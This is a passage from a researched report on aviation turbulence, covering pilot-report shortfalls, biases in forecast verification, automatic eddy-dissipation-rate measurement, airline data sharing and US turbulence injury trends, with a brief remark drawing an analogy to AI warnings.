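- **Doubt about the format.** Some pilots are unsure how to code a report or how to judge what they have met. About 71% of AOPA's respondents said that their initial training had put little or no emphasis on reporting. The FAA's manual tells pilots that the information matters more than the format.
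- **Workload.** Bad weather keeps pilots busy just when their reports would be most useful. To call flight service, they also have to leave the controller's frequency, find another one and answer what some of them called "20 questions".
- **Fear of enforcement.** A pilot with no instrument rating who strays into cloud may have to admit to breaking a rule in order to warn others. About 16% of AOPA's respondents raised this worry. NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System offers limited protection, but it is separate from weather reporting. Airline crews who run into unexpected turbulence probably have less to fear.
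- **Belief that reports go nowhere.** One pilot told a forecaster that he had looked for his own icing report in the system and it had never appeared.

In a later AOPA survey, 53% of pilots still said they rarely or never volunteered a report. Some thought controllers were too busy to take one, and others thought they had nothing to report because they flew only in good weather.

### Reports that never arrived

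The pilot who looked for his icing report had reason to be suspicious. Between March 2012 and December 2015, the NTSB investigated 16 accidents and incidents that revealed problems with pilot reports. It concluded that failures to pass on earlier pilots' reports had contributed to two of them.

In March 2012, severe icing covered the windscreen of a Learjet coming in to land at Anchorage. The crew could not see ahead, and the aircraft veered off the runway into a snow bank. About 15 minutes before the Learjet reached the ice, the Anchorage approach controller had learned that an F-16 pilot had reported severe icing at an air base seven miles away, but the controller did not tell the Learjet's crew.

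In August 2015, the crew of an Airbus A320 repeatedly asked a controller at the Denver centre about a gap in a line of thunderstorms. A Boeing 737 crew had just flown through it and told the controller that they weren't sure anyone would want to follow them. The controller did not pass this on. The Airbus flew into hail that shattered its windshield, but it landed safely and none of the 124 people aboard was hurt.

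Neither case involved clear air turbulence, and only two of the 16 involved airliners. The investigation is therefore better evidence of how reports get lost than of how often a lost report leads to a turbulence injury.

Lost reports also mislead forecasters. Around the time of a fatal crash near Nashville in February 2014, local controllers received 13 reports in about 100 minutes, most describing light to moderate icing. Only one reached the national system. The forecaster on duty saw one report of moderate icing and treated it as a one-off, and there was no icing advisory for the area before or after the crash. The NTSB did not blame the crash on the missing reports, but thought passing them on might have led to an advisory.

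The trouble at Nashville arose partly because controllers telephoned their reports to a contractor, and one controller estimated that nobody was available to take the call 20 to 30% of the time. In March 2016 the FAA cut out the contractor and had airport facilities enter reports themselves, which led to new mistakes. Some controllers coded urgent reports as routine, and one report listed an aircraft at 400,000 feet. The Aviation Weather Center's website cannot process a report with a formatting error, so a typing mistake can keep a warning off the map.

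Companies also keep reports to themselves. After one turbulence event, NCAR researchers found that the airline involved had access to more pilot reports than the public system did, including one with a "mayday" that had apparently come from another airline using the same private weather service. But after severe turbulence killed a United Airlines passenger and injured 74 other people in December 1997, United built software to send its crews' reports to the National Weather Service. Southwest also requires its dispatchers to share reports.

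### Errors of position and intensity

When pilots do report turbulence, they may give the wrong place or time. Sharman and colleagues compared about 450 pilot reports with automatic measurements of turbulence from the same United aircraft. The reports' median errors were about 50 kilometres horizontally, 200 seconds in time and 70 metres in height.

The errors in position and time may both arise because pilots wait a few minutes before reporting turbulence, then give the time and place of the call. An airliner flying at 500 miles an hour covers about 45 kilometres in 200 seconds, which is consistent with both errors. The researchers did not test this explanation.

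For most purposes these errors are tolerable. Patches of clear air turbulence are commonly 80 to 160 kilometres wide, so a report that is 50 kilometres off is often still in or near the patch. The reported height is much more accurate, which matters because the patches are shallow and crews often escape by climbing or descending. Sharman and colleagues thought the position error would have a negligible effect on their forecast scores, because the forecasts vary smoothly over such distances.

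But a median doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. In June 2015, turbulence over Nebraska seriously injured someone aboard a Bombardier jet. The NTSB found that the pilot report of it was wrong by more than 140 miles, 1,000 feet and about 20 minutes, and that a corrected version was also badly wrong. The captain had been flying the aircraft, requesting a course change and finding out who was hurt. A report like this could lead other crews to avoid smooth air while the actual turbulence remained unmarked.

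To find out how consistently pilots judge intensity, Sharman and colleagues went through 12 years of reports for pairs of aircraft at the same flight level, within 50 kilometres and ten minutes of each other. They found about 8,200 pairs above 20,000 feet and 3,600 between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. The two pilots gave the same intensity this often:

| Intensity | Above 20,000 feet | 10,000 to 20,000 feet |
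|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 84% | 64% |
| Light | 68% | 46% |
| Moderate | 85% | 75% |
| Severe | 86% | 77% |

Pilots' agreement on severe turbulence is impressive. Only about 1% of all reports are of severe turbulence, so two pilots would seldom both choose that word by chance. Agreement was poorer at lower altitudes, probably because aircraft there vary more in size. Sharman and colleagues did not use reports of light turbulence to test their forecasts, because pilots agreed on them least. Pilots may also agree without being accurate, because those on the same radio frequency can hear each other's reports and some may be influenced by them.

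The researchers also moved a random quarter of the reports up or down by one full class to see how much misjudged intensities might matter. The measured performance of their forecasts above 20,000 feet fell by about 5 or 6%.

Controllers can make a report less precise by merging it with others. Eleven minutes before the regional jet's report, a controller had entered a single routine report of moderate turbulence from "multiple" types of aircraft, somewhere in a triangle formed by three beacons, at between 24,000 and 34,000 feet. A pilot reading it could not tell how many aircraft had hit the turbulence, how big they were or where in the triangle they had been. The NTSB found merged reports like this in the system every day.

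### What a smooth report is worth

In a null report, a pilot reports not encountering the hazard. The meteorologist who coordinates warnings at the Aviation Weather Center said that null reports are just as valuable as any others, especially when they come from inside an area under an advisory.

Suppose a turbulence advisory covers parts of two states. Aircraft in the south are encountering moderate turbulence, but several crews in the north report a smooth ride, so the forecaster can move the advisory's northern edge south. If no reports come from the north, the forecaster has to guess whether the air is smooth, no one is flying there or pilots there aren't bothering to report. The NTSB's *Pilot Weather Reports (PIREPs)* (2017), a safety alert for pilots, notes that null reports, such as those of smooth air, also help controllers decide whether to send traffic back through altitudes they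 have been avoiding.

Pilots might also take smaller advisories more seriously. A safety adviser at AOPA cautioned that pilots who keep finding better weather than forecast may start to ignore warnings.

A null report, in which a pilot reports no turbulence, covers only one aircraft's path at one time, so a forecaster needs several recent ones before shrinking an advisory. Old null reports helped to reassure the crew of Japan Airlines flight 514.

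The Fort Worth control centre did not pass on null reports, according to one of its managers, although a meteorologist attached to the centre told the NTSB that they were important for the unit's work. The national system also rejected any report more than an hour old, because of the terms of an FAA contract. Pilots who waited until they had landed to report could easily miss that limit, but forecasters can still use reports that are two or three hours old.

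### The Alaska campaign

In 2014, Alaska's flight service stations began a campaign to get more and better pilot reports. They trained controllers and their own staff, surveyed pilots about why they did not report, and later aired a three-minute video on television. In July 2016 the stations handled more than 3,000 reports, 39% more than in July 2015, while their radio contacts with pilots rose by only 1.3%. Reports also increased in August and September compared with the year before.

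The increase is encouraging but hard to interpret. The NTSB acknowledged that different weather might have affected the numbers, and that nobody could separate the effects of the campaign's different parts. Some of the 39% may also have been a recovery from an unusually low starting point. In the video, released in February 2016, the manager of the stations' staff said he was worried about a recent fall in reports. The figure also doesn't measure whether the reports were accurate or useful.

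In 2008 the FAA and its partners ran a 90-day trial in which controllers around Seattle asked for at least three pilot reports an hour in certain weather. Unlike Alaska, the FAA never published a result.

### What has changed since 2017

The NTSB made 19 recommendations in 2017, 13 of them to the FAA. The FAA itself recognised some of the problems. Christiansen's 2016 presentation for the agency, *PIREPS Submission, Solicitation, and Dissemination*, had listed workload, too little automation and delay. The *PIREPs Executive Summary*, which calls the system antiquated, reports that focus groups run by the FAA's medical institute later identified the same problems as the NTSB.

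The FAA has carried out at least part of one recommendation, to give controllers clearer instructions. Its main order for controllers did not define an urgent report in 2017 but now does. The order still requires controllers to relay "operationally significant" reports without explaining the term, which was one of the NTSB's complaints.

The NTSB also wanted a reliable way for all eligible users to file reports electronically. Flying's *More on Pireps* recounts that the FAA responded by reminding pilots of an online form for registered users. The NTSB (2021) still repeated the recommendation in a letter to the FAA, along with its call for a tool that would fill in an aircraft's type, position, time and altitude from the controller's display. It rated the FAA's response on encouraging companies to share their reports "unacceptable", and asked the FAA instead to require airlines to share all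 their turbulence observations and reports of smooth rides as a condition of approving their enhanced weather information systems.

The same letter included a request to put a turbulence nowcast into regular use, which the National Weather Service did in July 2026.

Progress on the reporting system has been slow. *Pilot Report System Modernization* (Avjian, Fronzak and Strand, 2020) describes how the FAA asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to plan a replacement. By January 2024 the project was in its fifth year. *FAA Pilot Report System Modernization* (Avjian, Fronzak and colleagues, 2024) covers research on "smart solicitation" and on ways to turn radio conversations between pilots and controllers into reports. If the second idea works, a pilot will only have to mention a rough ride to a controller, and no one will have to file a report or type it in. But both ideas were still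 being researched in 2024, and the FAA may well not have the automated system that the NTSB asked for in 2017.

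## What do voluntary reports leave out, and what does automatic measurement add?

Pilot reports cover only what pilots choose to mention, and pilots seldom mention smooth air. The reports therefore make turbulence look far more common than it is, and nobody can use them to work out how often a forecaster's warnings are false. Many airliners now carry software that measures the air every minute, whether it is rough or smooth, which solves most of this problem. But an aircraft can measure only the air it flies through, and crews fly around turbulence when they can, so the measurements still miss some of it.

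### Two records of the same skies

Sharman and colleagues sorted 12 years of pilot reports by intensity. About 55% described smooth air, 27% light turbulence, 17% moderate and 1% severe. Automatic readings from Boeing 757s suggest that these reports overrepresent moderate and severe turbulence. Of those readings, 99.6% fell in the lowest band, which includes both smooth air and light turbulence, so at most 0.4% showed moderate or worse turbulence, compared with about 18% of the pilot reports.

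The two records don't match exactly in place and time. The 757s were all cruising, while the pilot reports came from aircraft of many sizes and from as low as 10,000 feet. These mismatches are unlikely to explain a 45-fold difference. If both sets of percentages described the same air, pilots would have to be about 55 times as likely to report a stretch of moderate or worse turbulence as a stretch of anything milder. Abernethy and Sharman also concluded that pilots substantially under-report smooth air, in *Clear-Air Turbulence Nowcasting and Forecasting Using In-Situ Turbulence Data*.

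A report of rough air at 34,000 feet is useful to a crew choosing an altitude, no matter how many smooth flights went unreported. The missing reports are a much bigger problem for people who test forecasts.

### Why pilot reports cannot give a false alarm ratio

If H is the number of hits (rough air that the forecast flagged), M the number of misses (rough air that it didn't) and F the number of false alarms, the standard formulas, as given by Mahoney, Henderson and colleagues, in *The Real-Time Verification System (RTVS) and Its Application to Aviation Weather Forecasts*, are:

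probability of detection = H / (H + M)

false alarm ratio = F / (H + F)

The first formula counts only passages through rough air. The second counts both rough and smooth passages, which pilots report at very different rates. Suppose pilots report a fraction *a* of their rough passages and a fraction *b* of their smooth ones. An analyst with only the reports would count *a*H hits, *a*M misses and *b*F false alarms. In the first formula, *a* cancels out. The second becomes *b*F / (*a*H + *b*F), which depends on pilots' reporting habits as well as on the forecast.

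In an invented example, aircraft make a million passages through patches of air, 1,000 of them rough and 999,000 smooth. The forecast flags 76% of the rough passages and 21% of the smooth ones, about the same rates as the new index in the 2026 Richardson number study. Pilots report half of the rough passages but only 1 in 2,000 of the smooth ones.

| | Rough | Smooth | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
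| All flagged passages | 760 | 209,790 | 99.6% |
| Flagged passages that pilots reported | 380 | 105 | 22% |
| All unflagged passages | 240 | 789,210 | |
| Unflagged passages that pilots reported | 120 | 395 | |

From the reports, the analyst would conclude that about four in five warnings were correct, but the true figure was about 1 in 277. Every pilot told the truth, and the error comes entirely from the smooth flights that pilots did not report.

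Suppose a campaign persuades pilots to report ten times as many smooth passages. This better reporting would raise the false alarm ratio in the reports from 22% to 73%, making the forecasters look worse even though the forecast hadn't changed.

*Graphical Turbulence Guidance 2 (GTG2)* (Takacs, Holland and colleagues, 2004) assessed the second version of GTG over one winter and left out the false alarm ratio for this reason, citing a demonstration from 2000. In its data for the upper air, reports of moderate or worse turbulence outnumbered reports of smooth air by more than two to one. At one threshold, the six-hour forecast caught about 70% of the rough reports and wrongly flagged 16% of the smooth ones. A false alarm ratio calculated from those reports would have been about 9%. Yet the forecast flagged 27% of the airspace at that threshold, and Sharman and colleagues estimate that no more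 than 1% of the airspace has moderate or worse turbulence. At least 96% of the flagged air must therefore have been free of it.

### Detection rates and who reports

In the example, the detection rate is 76% (380 out of 500) both in the reports and in reality because the fraction *a* cancels. This requires pilots to be equally likely to report rough air whether or not the forecast flagged it. The pilot surveys contradict that assumption, since most respondents rarely or never filed a report when the weather matched the forecast.

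Suppose pilots meet rough air 1,000 times and were warned 760 of those times, so the true detection rate is 76%. If they report 30% of the encounters with warnings and 80% of those without, the reports contain 228 hits and 192 misses, and the detection rate appears to be 54%. But controllers have to ask for reports where turbulence is forecast, which raises the apparent rate. If pilots report 70% of the encounters with warnings and 30% of those without, detection appears to be 88%. Both effects are real, and nobody seems to know which is larger.

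Takacs and colleagues advised readers to use detection rates to compare forecasts, not as probabilities. Even a comparison may be unfair if pilots have seen only one of the forecasts. In the 2003 test, GTG's detection rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the official advisories. Pilots would have known the advisories better, so if they tended not to report turbulence that an advisory had led them to expect, the advisories' detection rate would have been too low. This effect could explain the whole gap, but not why the advisories flagged nearly twice as much airspace, because that figure does not come from pilots.

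### Warnings that crews heed

Pilots are often encouraged to avoid air that is forecast to be turbulent, and crews that avoid it collect no evidence of whether it was rough. Mahoney and colleagues gave this as one reason why the usual statistics for testing forecasts fail.

In the example, suppose that crews avoid half of the flagged air and that every aircraft reports everything it meets. The rough passages would then be 380 hits and 240 misses, so the measured detection rate would fall from 76% to 61%. If crews avoided all of the flagged air, there would be no hits and 240 misses, and the measured rate would be zero, even though the forecast would be as good as before and far more useful.

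The false alarm ratio stays at 99.6% if crews avoid rough and smooth parts of the flagged air equally often. It rises if they avoid the rough parts more often, which seems likely because crews often follow an aircraft ahead in leaving a bumpy altitude.

Automatic measurement still misses the turbulence that aircraft avoid. *Methods for prediction of aircraft turbulence and their validation* (Sharman, 2023) lists an "unknown avoidance bias" first among its caveats about automatic readings. Years earlier, Sharman and colleagues had found that readings from the 757s differed from a distribution estimated with a weather model, and suggested that the airlines' success in avoiding turbulence might explain the difference.

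Weather balloons offer a partial check because they drift with the wind and cannot steer around turbulence. Sharman cites a 2023 study by Ko and colleagues, who estimated turbulence from detailed balloon soundings and found statistics consistent with those from aircraft in the same regions. Both datasets showed very little moderate or worse turbulence. The agreement is reassuring, but balloons go up only twice a day from widely spaced sites, so the comparison could easily miss a modest bias. Sharman also called for research flights with several aircraft, including some that would enter turbulence deliberately.

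### How an aircraft measures the air

Aircraft carry no turbulence meter, but software can estimate the eddy dissipation rate (EDR) from the readings of their flight and navigation instruments. *An Update on the FAA Aviation Weather Research Program's In Situ Turbulence Measurement...* (Cornman, Meymaris and Limber) describes two methods that NCAR developed.

The older method starts with how hard the aircraft shakes. An accelerometer records the vertical jolts, and the software divides their typical size by a factor for how strongly that aircraft responds to gusts:

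EDR = σ / √I

Here σ is the root-mean-square vertical acceleration, and I depends on the aircraft's type, weight, altitude and speed. To use invented numbers, a heavy aircraft might shake at 0.15 g and have a response factor (√I) of 0.5, while a light one in the same air shakes at 0.30 g and has a factor of 1.0. Both get an EDR of 0.3, although their pilots might well have described the turbulence differently. But someone has to work out the response factor for every aircraft type and flight condition.

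The newer method avoids this by calculating the vertical wind directly. With the wings level and the angles small, the formula is roughly:

vertical wind = climb rate + airspeed × (angle of attack − pitch)

Pitch is the angle of the nose above the horizon, and the angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. In smooth, level flight the two are equal. If an aircraft flying level at 230 metres per second has an angle of attack half a degree (0.0087 radians) greater than its pitch, the air must be rising at about 2 metres per second. The calculation doesn't use the aircraft's weight or the shape of its wings.

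NCAR's current software, as Sharman describes it, then turns the vertical wind into an EDR:

1. It takes about eight readings a second and groups them into ten-second windows of 80 readings. A new window starts every five seconds, so there are 12 a minute. Cornman and colleagues had found that strong, isolated jolts typically last between 5 and 15 seconds.
2. For each window, it calculates how much of the variation in vertical wind occurs at each frequency, and keeps the range from 0.5 to 3.5 cycles a second. At a typical cruising speed, those frequencies correspond to eddies between about 60 and 400 metres across, which includes the ones that shake airliners.
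3. It fits a standard curve. In well-developed turbulence, the energy of the gusts falls off as frequency to the power of −5/3. The shape of the curve is the same in gentle and violent turbulence, and its height gives the dissipation rate.
4. It records the average and the peak EDR of the 12 windows. If the two are close, the minute was evenly bumpy. If the peak is much higher, there was probably a single jolt.

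By convention, turbulence is reported as the cube root of the dissipation rate, called the EDR, because this number rises in step with what people on board feel. If all the gusts become twice as fast, the dissipation rate rises eightfold but the EDR only doubles.

A sensor glitch can look like turbulence because it makes the calculated wind jump suddenly, as a violent gust does. Cornman and colleagues' software checks whether the aircraft lurched at the same moment. If it didn't, the software treats the jump as an error.

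They also tested whether an EDR can be used to predict how much a particular aircraft would shake. They used EDRs from about 40 hours of flight in a NASA Boeing 757 to predict the shaking in each minute, then compared the predictions with accelerometer readings. The correlation was 0.94 for typical shaking and 0.95 for the strongest. A pilot of a small jet could therefore use a reading from a large one, given the right response factor.

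People still have to set the thresholds for light, moderate and severe turbulence. Sharman gives ICAO's 2001 thresholds for medium-sized aircraft as 0.10, 0.3 and 0.5, but NCAR uses 0.15, 0.22 and 0.34. A reading of 0.25 would be light on ICAO's scale and moderate on NCAR's. Different companies' software can also give different figures for the same air. The FAA recommended an initial set of standards in 2014 to make these figures comparable, according to *In Situ EDR Algorithm Standards Analyses* (Emanuel, Sherry and colleagues, 2018).

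### Getting the readings off the aircraft

Airlines pay to transmit data from the air, so early systems sent as little as possible. Abernethy and Sharman describe how United's aircraft sorted each minute's typical and near-peak turbulence values into eight bands and sent both as a single text character.

Another way to save money is to send fewer messages. NCAR's *In-Situ Turbulence Diagnosis* contrasts United's 757s, which sent a reading every minute, with about 70 Delta 737s, which sent one immediately if the EDR passed a threshold and otherwise every 15 minutes. An airliner covers about 180 kilometres in 15 minutes, but the Delta aircraft were still measuring between messages, so an analyst who knew the rule could infer that the EDR had stayed below the threshold, provided that the data link was working. A pilot's silence is harder to interpret, because the air may have been smooth or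 the pilot may have been busy or uninterested.

Most automatic readings are in effect null reports, which pilots rarely provide, so researchers can use them to count false alarms, at least in air that crews did not avoid. The choice of test data also affects how good a forecast appears to be. When Abernethy and Sharman used automatic readings instead of pilot reports as input to GTG, the forecast had an AUC of 0.84 when tested against automatic readings and 0.79 against pilot reports.

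### Turbulence Aware in 2026

The largest programme for sharing these readings is Turbulence Aware, which the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, launched in 2018. In April 2026, IATA (2026) counted 31 airlines supplying data. Their reports have more than tripled in six years:

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft reporting | 1,450 | 3,344 |
| Reports in the year | 19.0 million | 64.0 million |

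The 2025 figures average about 52 reports per aircraft per day. At one report a minute, that would cover less than an hour of flying, so many of the aircraft probably send readings only at longer intervals or when they meet turbulence.

Each report contains the time, position and altitude, the average and peak EDR, the wind and the temperature. The aircraft sends the report to its airline, which passes it to IATA. IATA checks it, removes anything that identifies the airline and shares it with the other participants. Pilots can see the reports as coloured symbols on the cockpit map, according to Frequent Business Traveler's *Lufthansa Joins IATA Turbulence Aware Program* (2026). IATA has also made agreements with companies such as The Weather Company, so pilots and dispatchers can get the data in software they already use (IATA, 2024).

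Coverage is growing but uneven. Aeromexico joined in 2026 with 90 Boeing aircraft, and IATA put Latin American coverage at more than 3,200 flights a day, 25% more than in 2024. The readings may be most valuable over oceans. One airline quoted by IATA said its Pacific flights had previously relied largely on forecasts because its pilots could get few real-time reports.

IATA also promotes the programme to air traffic controllers, who could stop using busy radio channels to ask for ride reports, and to weather services, which could check their forecasts against the readings. The data are not public. Airlines own their readings, and Sharman noted in 2023 that outsiders had to pay for access to IATA's database. In the United States, a government archive holds EDR readings from Delta and Southwest, but Sharman described those from other airlines as proprietary. He said the obstacles to sharing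 were the cost of transmission and airlines' nervousness about litigation. Presumably they worry that an injured passenger's lawyer could use a record of severe turbulence against them.

A possible way around both obstacles is ADS-B, the radio signal that aircraft already broadcast so that others can track them. The signal includes the aircraft's rate of climb or descent, from which NCAR researchers are trying to estimate turbulence. Airlines would not have to join anything or pay for extra messages. But turbulence is difficult to estimate from the signal because it gives only about one reading a second, rounded to roughly 0.3 metres per second.

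### The air that nobody has flown through

One of IATA's stated aims is to eliminate blind spots. More members will improve coverage on routes that airliners already use, but they can't provide readings where nobody flies. The readings are also concentrated in the daytime and stop at about 45,000 feet. They don't show whether the turbulence came from a mountain, a storm or a jet stream, so a researcher who wants only clear air turbulence has to identify it using other data.

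Even on a busy route, the first aircraft to reach a new patch of turbulence gets no warning from its own EDR software. Forward-looking lidar could provide one. *Clear-Air Turbulence and Aviation Operations* (Di Vito, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. One, developed in NASA's ACLAIM project, tracks fine particles carried by the wind and can detect turbulence several miles ahead. The other detects small variations in air density, so it doesn't need particles. In 2013 flight tests, the European project DELICAT used an ultraviolet lidar of this second kind to detect signs of turbulence 10 to 15 kilometres ahead.

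At cruising speed, that gives 50 to 75 seconds of warning. The cabin attendant on Japan Airlines flight 514 had about 15 seconds between the first jolt and the one that injured her, so an extra minute could have given her time to sit down and fasten her belt. But a minute would often be too little for a crew to get clearance and climb or descend out of a layer several thousand feet deep.

Lidar could also slightly reduce the avoidance problem, because an aircraft that detected turbulence ahead and turned away would still have a record of it. But in 2025, 12 years after the DELICAT flights, Di Vito and colleagues still described lidar as a promising technology on its way into commercial aviation.

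## Have forecasts and reports reduced turbulence injuries?

Forecasts and reports have probably prevented some turbulence injuries, but the accident record doesn't show how many. Between 1989 and 2018, forecasts improved and airlines began to measure turbulence automatically, yet the rate of turbulence accidents on US airlines showed no clear trend. The lack of a clear trend doesn't rule out a real benefit, but it makes aviation's warnings a less proven model for AI than they might seem.

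### Injuries on US airlines since 1980

From 1980 through 2008, the FAA counted 234 turbulence accidents on US airlines, with 298 serious injuries and three deaths. Flight attendants suffered 184 of the serious injuries and passengers 114. Yearly figures on the FAA's later *Turbulence* safety page add up to another 206 serious injuries from 2009 through 2024, 166 of them to crew. The average rose from about 10 serious injuries a year to 13. Passenger injuries fell from about 4 a year to 2.5, while crew injuries rose from about 6 to 10.

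Traffic also changed over these decades, so injury rates are a better guide than injury counts. The table combines the FAA's injury counts with traffic totals for 2014 from the Flight Safety Foundation and for 2021 from IO-Aero's *US Flying Cat* (2023). The 2009 traffic totals are calculated from accident rates in AeroSafety World (2010).

| Year | Serious injuries | Flights (millions) | Injuries per million flights | Injuries per million flight hours |
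|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 18 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2014 | 6 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | 6 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The apparent halving of the rate by 2021 is misleading, because 2014 was an unusually good year and the pandemic was still disrupting travel in 2021. Serious injuries then rose to 23 in 2024, the highest count in the FAA's table, which ends that year. With that many injuries, US airlines would have needed about 13 million flights in 2024 to match the 2009 rate. There were about 20 serious injuries a year from 2022 to 2024, compared with 12 a year from 2009 to 2019. That increase is probably too large to be chance, but the counts don't show what caused it.

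The injury counts are uncertain. In 2018 the FAA published a table with 44 serious injuries for 2016 and 17 for 2017. The Flight Safety Foundation (2018) reported this as a sharp fall. The current table lists 13 for each year. The older figures may have included some minor injuries, but the FAA's page does not explain the change.

Official counts also leave out many injured people. An injury counts as serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital or involves certain kinds of harm, such as most broken bones. Claims Journal's *American Flight Highlights Hazards Posed by Turbulence* (2017) describes an American Airlines flight from Athens on which turbulence put ten people in hospital. All went home within hours, so the flight probably never entered the statistics. In *Turbulence Related Accidents*, Eick used a wider set of sources and counted 1,109 minor injuries and 225 serious ones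 from 1998 to 2013.

### Who gets hurt

The most thorough study of these accidents is the NTSB's *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Air Carrier Operations* (2021). Its researchers analysed all 111 turbulence accidents on US airlines from 2009 to 2018, and read crew statements to find out where people were and what they were doing. They also interviewed staff at 10 airlines and 11 air traffic control facilities, and investigated 10 new accidents in detail.

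Turbulence accounted for more than a third of all airline accidents in that decade, mainly because other kinds of accident had become rarer. The 111 accidents caused 123 serious injuries and no deaths. Flight attendants suffered 97 of the injuries, most often while preparing the cabin for landing, and passengers suffered 26.

Of the injuries to attendants whose location was known, 88% happened at the back of the aircraft. Attendants spend a lot of time in the rear galley, which could explain this, so the NTSB compared how often crew members not wearing belts were seriously injured in each part of the aircraft. Serious injuries occurred in 67 of 129 at the back, 6 of 45 at the front and 2 of 42 in the middle, so the back seems to be more dangerous. In unpublished NASA flight tests with a Boeing 757, loads in the rear galley were 40% higher than at the aircraft's centre of gravity.

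The NTSB's trend data also show that serious injuries to passengers have become rarer per flight hour since the 1990s, while injuries to attendants have not. Warnings may have contributed to this difference. When pilots expect rough air, they turn on the seat-belt sign. Passengers then sit down, but attendants often stay on their feet to check belts and put equipment away. Passengers may also have become more willing to keep their belts fastened throughout the flight, which would protect them even without a warning.

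### Storms and clear air

Forecasts of clear air turbulence can prevent only some of these accidents. The NTSB attributed 64 of the 111 to storms and other convection, 32 to clear air, 8 to mountain waves and 3 to the wakes of other aircraft, with 4 unknown. Its clear air category included some flights through thin or layered cloud. In July 2025, turbulence injured 25 people on a Delta flight that met an updraught while skirting bad weather, according to AeroInside's *Delta A339 near Minneapolis on Jul 30th 2025, turbulence injures 25* (2025). That accident would not belong in the clear air category.

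By contrast, the FAA's *NASDAC Turbulence Study* (2004), which covered 1992 to 2001, found that accident investigators had cited clear air turbulence more often than any other kind in airline accidents. Better forecasts may not explain the change. The NTSB reviewed each accident and classified it afresh, so the two studies may have classified similar accidents differently.

The altitude at which turbulence accidents happen also varies by country. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, turbulence caused 37 of 67 accidents to large aircraft in Japan, and about 70% of the turbulence accidents happened above 20,000 feet. In the United States, about half happened during descent or approach, often at lower altitudes.

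### Most crews had some warning

In 59 of the 111 accidents, the pilots knew beforehand that they might meet turbulence. In 33 they did not, and in the other 19 the NTSB could not tell. Crews therefore had some warning in 64% of the accidents where the NTSB could determine what they knew. The NTSB defined awareness broadly, to include a weather briefing, a storm on the radar or a few light bumps.

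This figure is not enough to tell whether warnings do much good, because a warning that works leaves no accident to count. Suppose that crews have some warning before 90% of their encounters with rough air. If 64% of the accidents come from those encounters, a warned encounter is about a fifth as likely to injure someone as an unwarned one. If crews have a warning before just 64% of encounters, warnings make no difference. The NTSB had no count of the encounters that ended safely, so it could not tell these cases apart.

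Automatic turbulence measurements could help show whether warnings reduce injuries. An airline could take every flight on which its aircraft recorded moderate or worse turbulence, check whether the crew had been warned, and compare injury rates on flights with and without a warning. It would need to compare flights through turbulence of similar severity, since forecasters are more likely to warn of the worst turbulence.

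### What airlines have tried

The most suggestive evidence comes from Delta, which gave pilots a tablet app that combined turbulence forecasts with automatic readings from aircraft. The Points Guy's *This Is the Reason You Aren't Feeling as Much Turbulence* (2018) reports that a government scientist who tracked automatic turbulence reports had noticed that Delta was the only airline whose encounters with stronger turbulence had fallen over three years. The other airlines are a rough comparison group because they flew in much the same weather. But the account is second-hand and gives no figures, and changes in Delta's routes or fleet could have had the same effect.

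Fewer encounters should mean fewer injuries, and Delta has said that its injuries fell. In *Airline Perspective on Turbulence*, a presentation for the airline, Staigle (2018) wrote that injuries were "trending down" and mentioned changes in crew behaviour as well as the new tools. A Delta executive quoted by IATA spoke of "significant reductions" in crew injuries, but neither gave a number.

Seating flight attendants earlier in the descent is a simpler measure. In 2001 an industry and government safety team estimated that attendants were nearly 24 times as likely as passengers to suffer a serious turbulence injury. It proposed that everyone be belted in below 20,000 feet during descent. Twenty years later the NTSB knew of no airline that had done this. A flight attendants' union told the NTSB that one airline had refused to raise the altitude at which attendants sit down from 10,000 to 18,000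 feet because it feared that shorter cabin service would put it at a disadvantage.

Southwest has since made a partial change. Fortune (2024) reported that from 4 December 2024 its attendants would start preparing the cabin for landing at 18,000 feet instead of 10,000. The airline hoped to cut crew injuries by as much as 20%, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *These Are the Flights That Southwest Will Cut Onboard Drinks Service* (2025). That seems possible, since at least 32 of the 111 accidents in the NTSB's figures happened below 20,000 feet during descent. Attendants still have to prepare the cabin, so some of the risk will move to higher altitudes, but the air there is usually smoother. At one airline, 72% of the automatic readings of moderate or worse turbulence in 2018 came from below 20,000 feet. Most clear air turbulence near jet streams occurs above that altitude, so the change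 should protect attendants mainly from other kinds of turbulence.

IATA's *SIRM Insights* lists seating crew by 10,000 feet among measures "proven effective", and Delta Air Lines' *Safety in Flight* says that Delta introduced such a policy in 2025. But 10,000 feet may not be high enough. Most of the airlines the NTSB interviewed already had that policy, and attendants acknowledged that they could be much lower by the time they sat down.

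The NTSB made 21 new recommendations. It asked the FAA to recommend specific altitudes at which flight attendants should be seated. It also called for including weather data in the signals that aircraft broadcast and for studying how loads vary along the cabin.

### Seat belts and strong aircraft

A fastened seat belt protects people whether or not anyone saw the turbulence coming. Records showed only one of the 123 people seriously injured in the NTSB study wearing a belt, and Japanese investigators thought the injured passengers on that person's flight had probably not fastened their belts properly. Belt use was unknown for 24 others. An FAA circular cited by the NTSB found only four serious injuries to seated, belted people between 1980 and 2003, excluding cases in which someone else fell on them.

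Singapore Airlines flight SQ321 in May 2024 shows why seat belts matter so much. *Assessment policy of post-traumatic stress disorder in aviation* reports that the vertical load went from 1.35 g to −1.5 g and back to 1.5 g. One person died and 70 were injured. At −1.5 g the cabin accelerates downwards faster than a falling object, so anyone without a belt moves towards the ceiling. If that load lasted, a person with a metre of headroom would hit the ceiling in under 0.4 seconds, which is too little time to fasten a belt. They would hit it at about 5 metres per second, roughly the speed of a headfirst fall from 1.5 metres.

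Seat belts do not protect everyone on board, because attendants cannot wear them while they work and US rules allow children under two to sit on an adult's lap. The NTSB described accidents in which adults lost hold of babies, though none of the babies suffered serious injuries. It asked the FAA and the airline associations to encourage parents to use child seats.

Aircraft also have protection that does not depend on a forecast. Designers must show that an airliner can bear 1.5 times the strongest loads they expect it to meet in service, including those from gusts. This has worked well. None of the 111 accidents substantially damaged the aircraft, and only five caused minor damage, mostly to cabin fittings such as seats and ceiling panels. However, one of the ten accidents that the NTSB investigated separately did cause substantial damage, to a regional jet over North Carolina in 2020.

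### A changing climate

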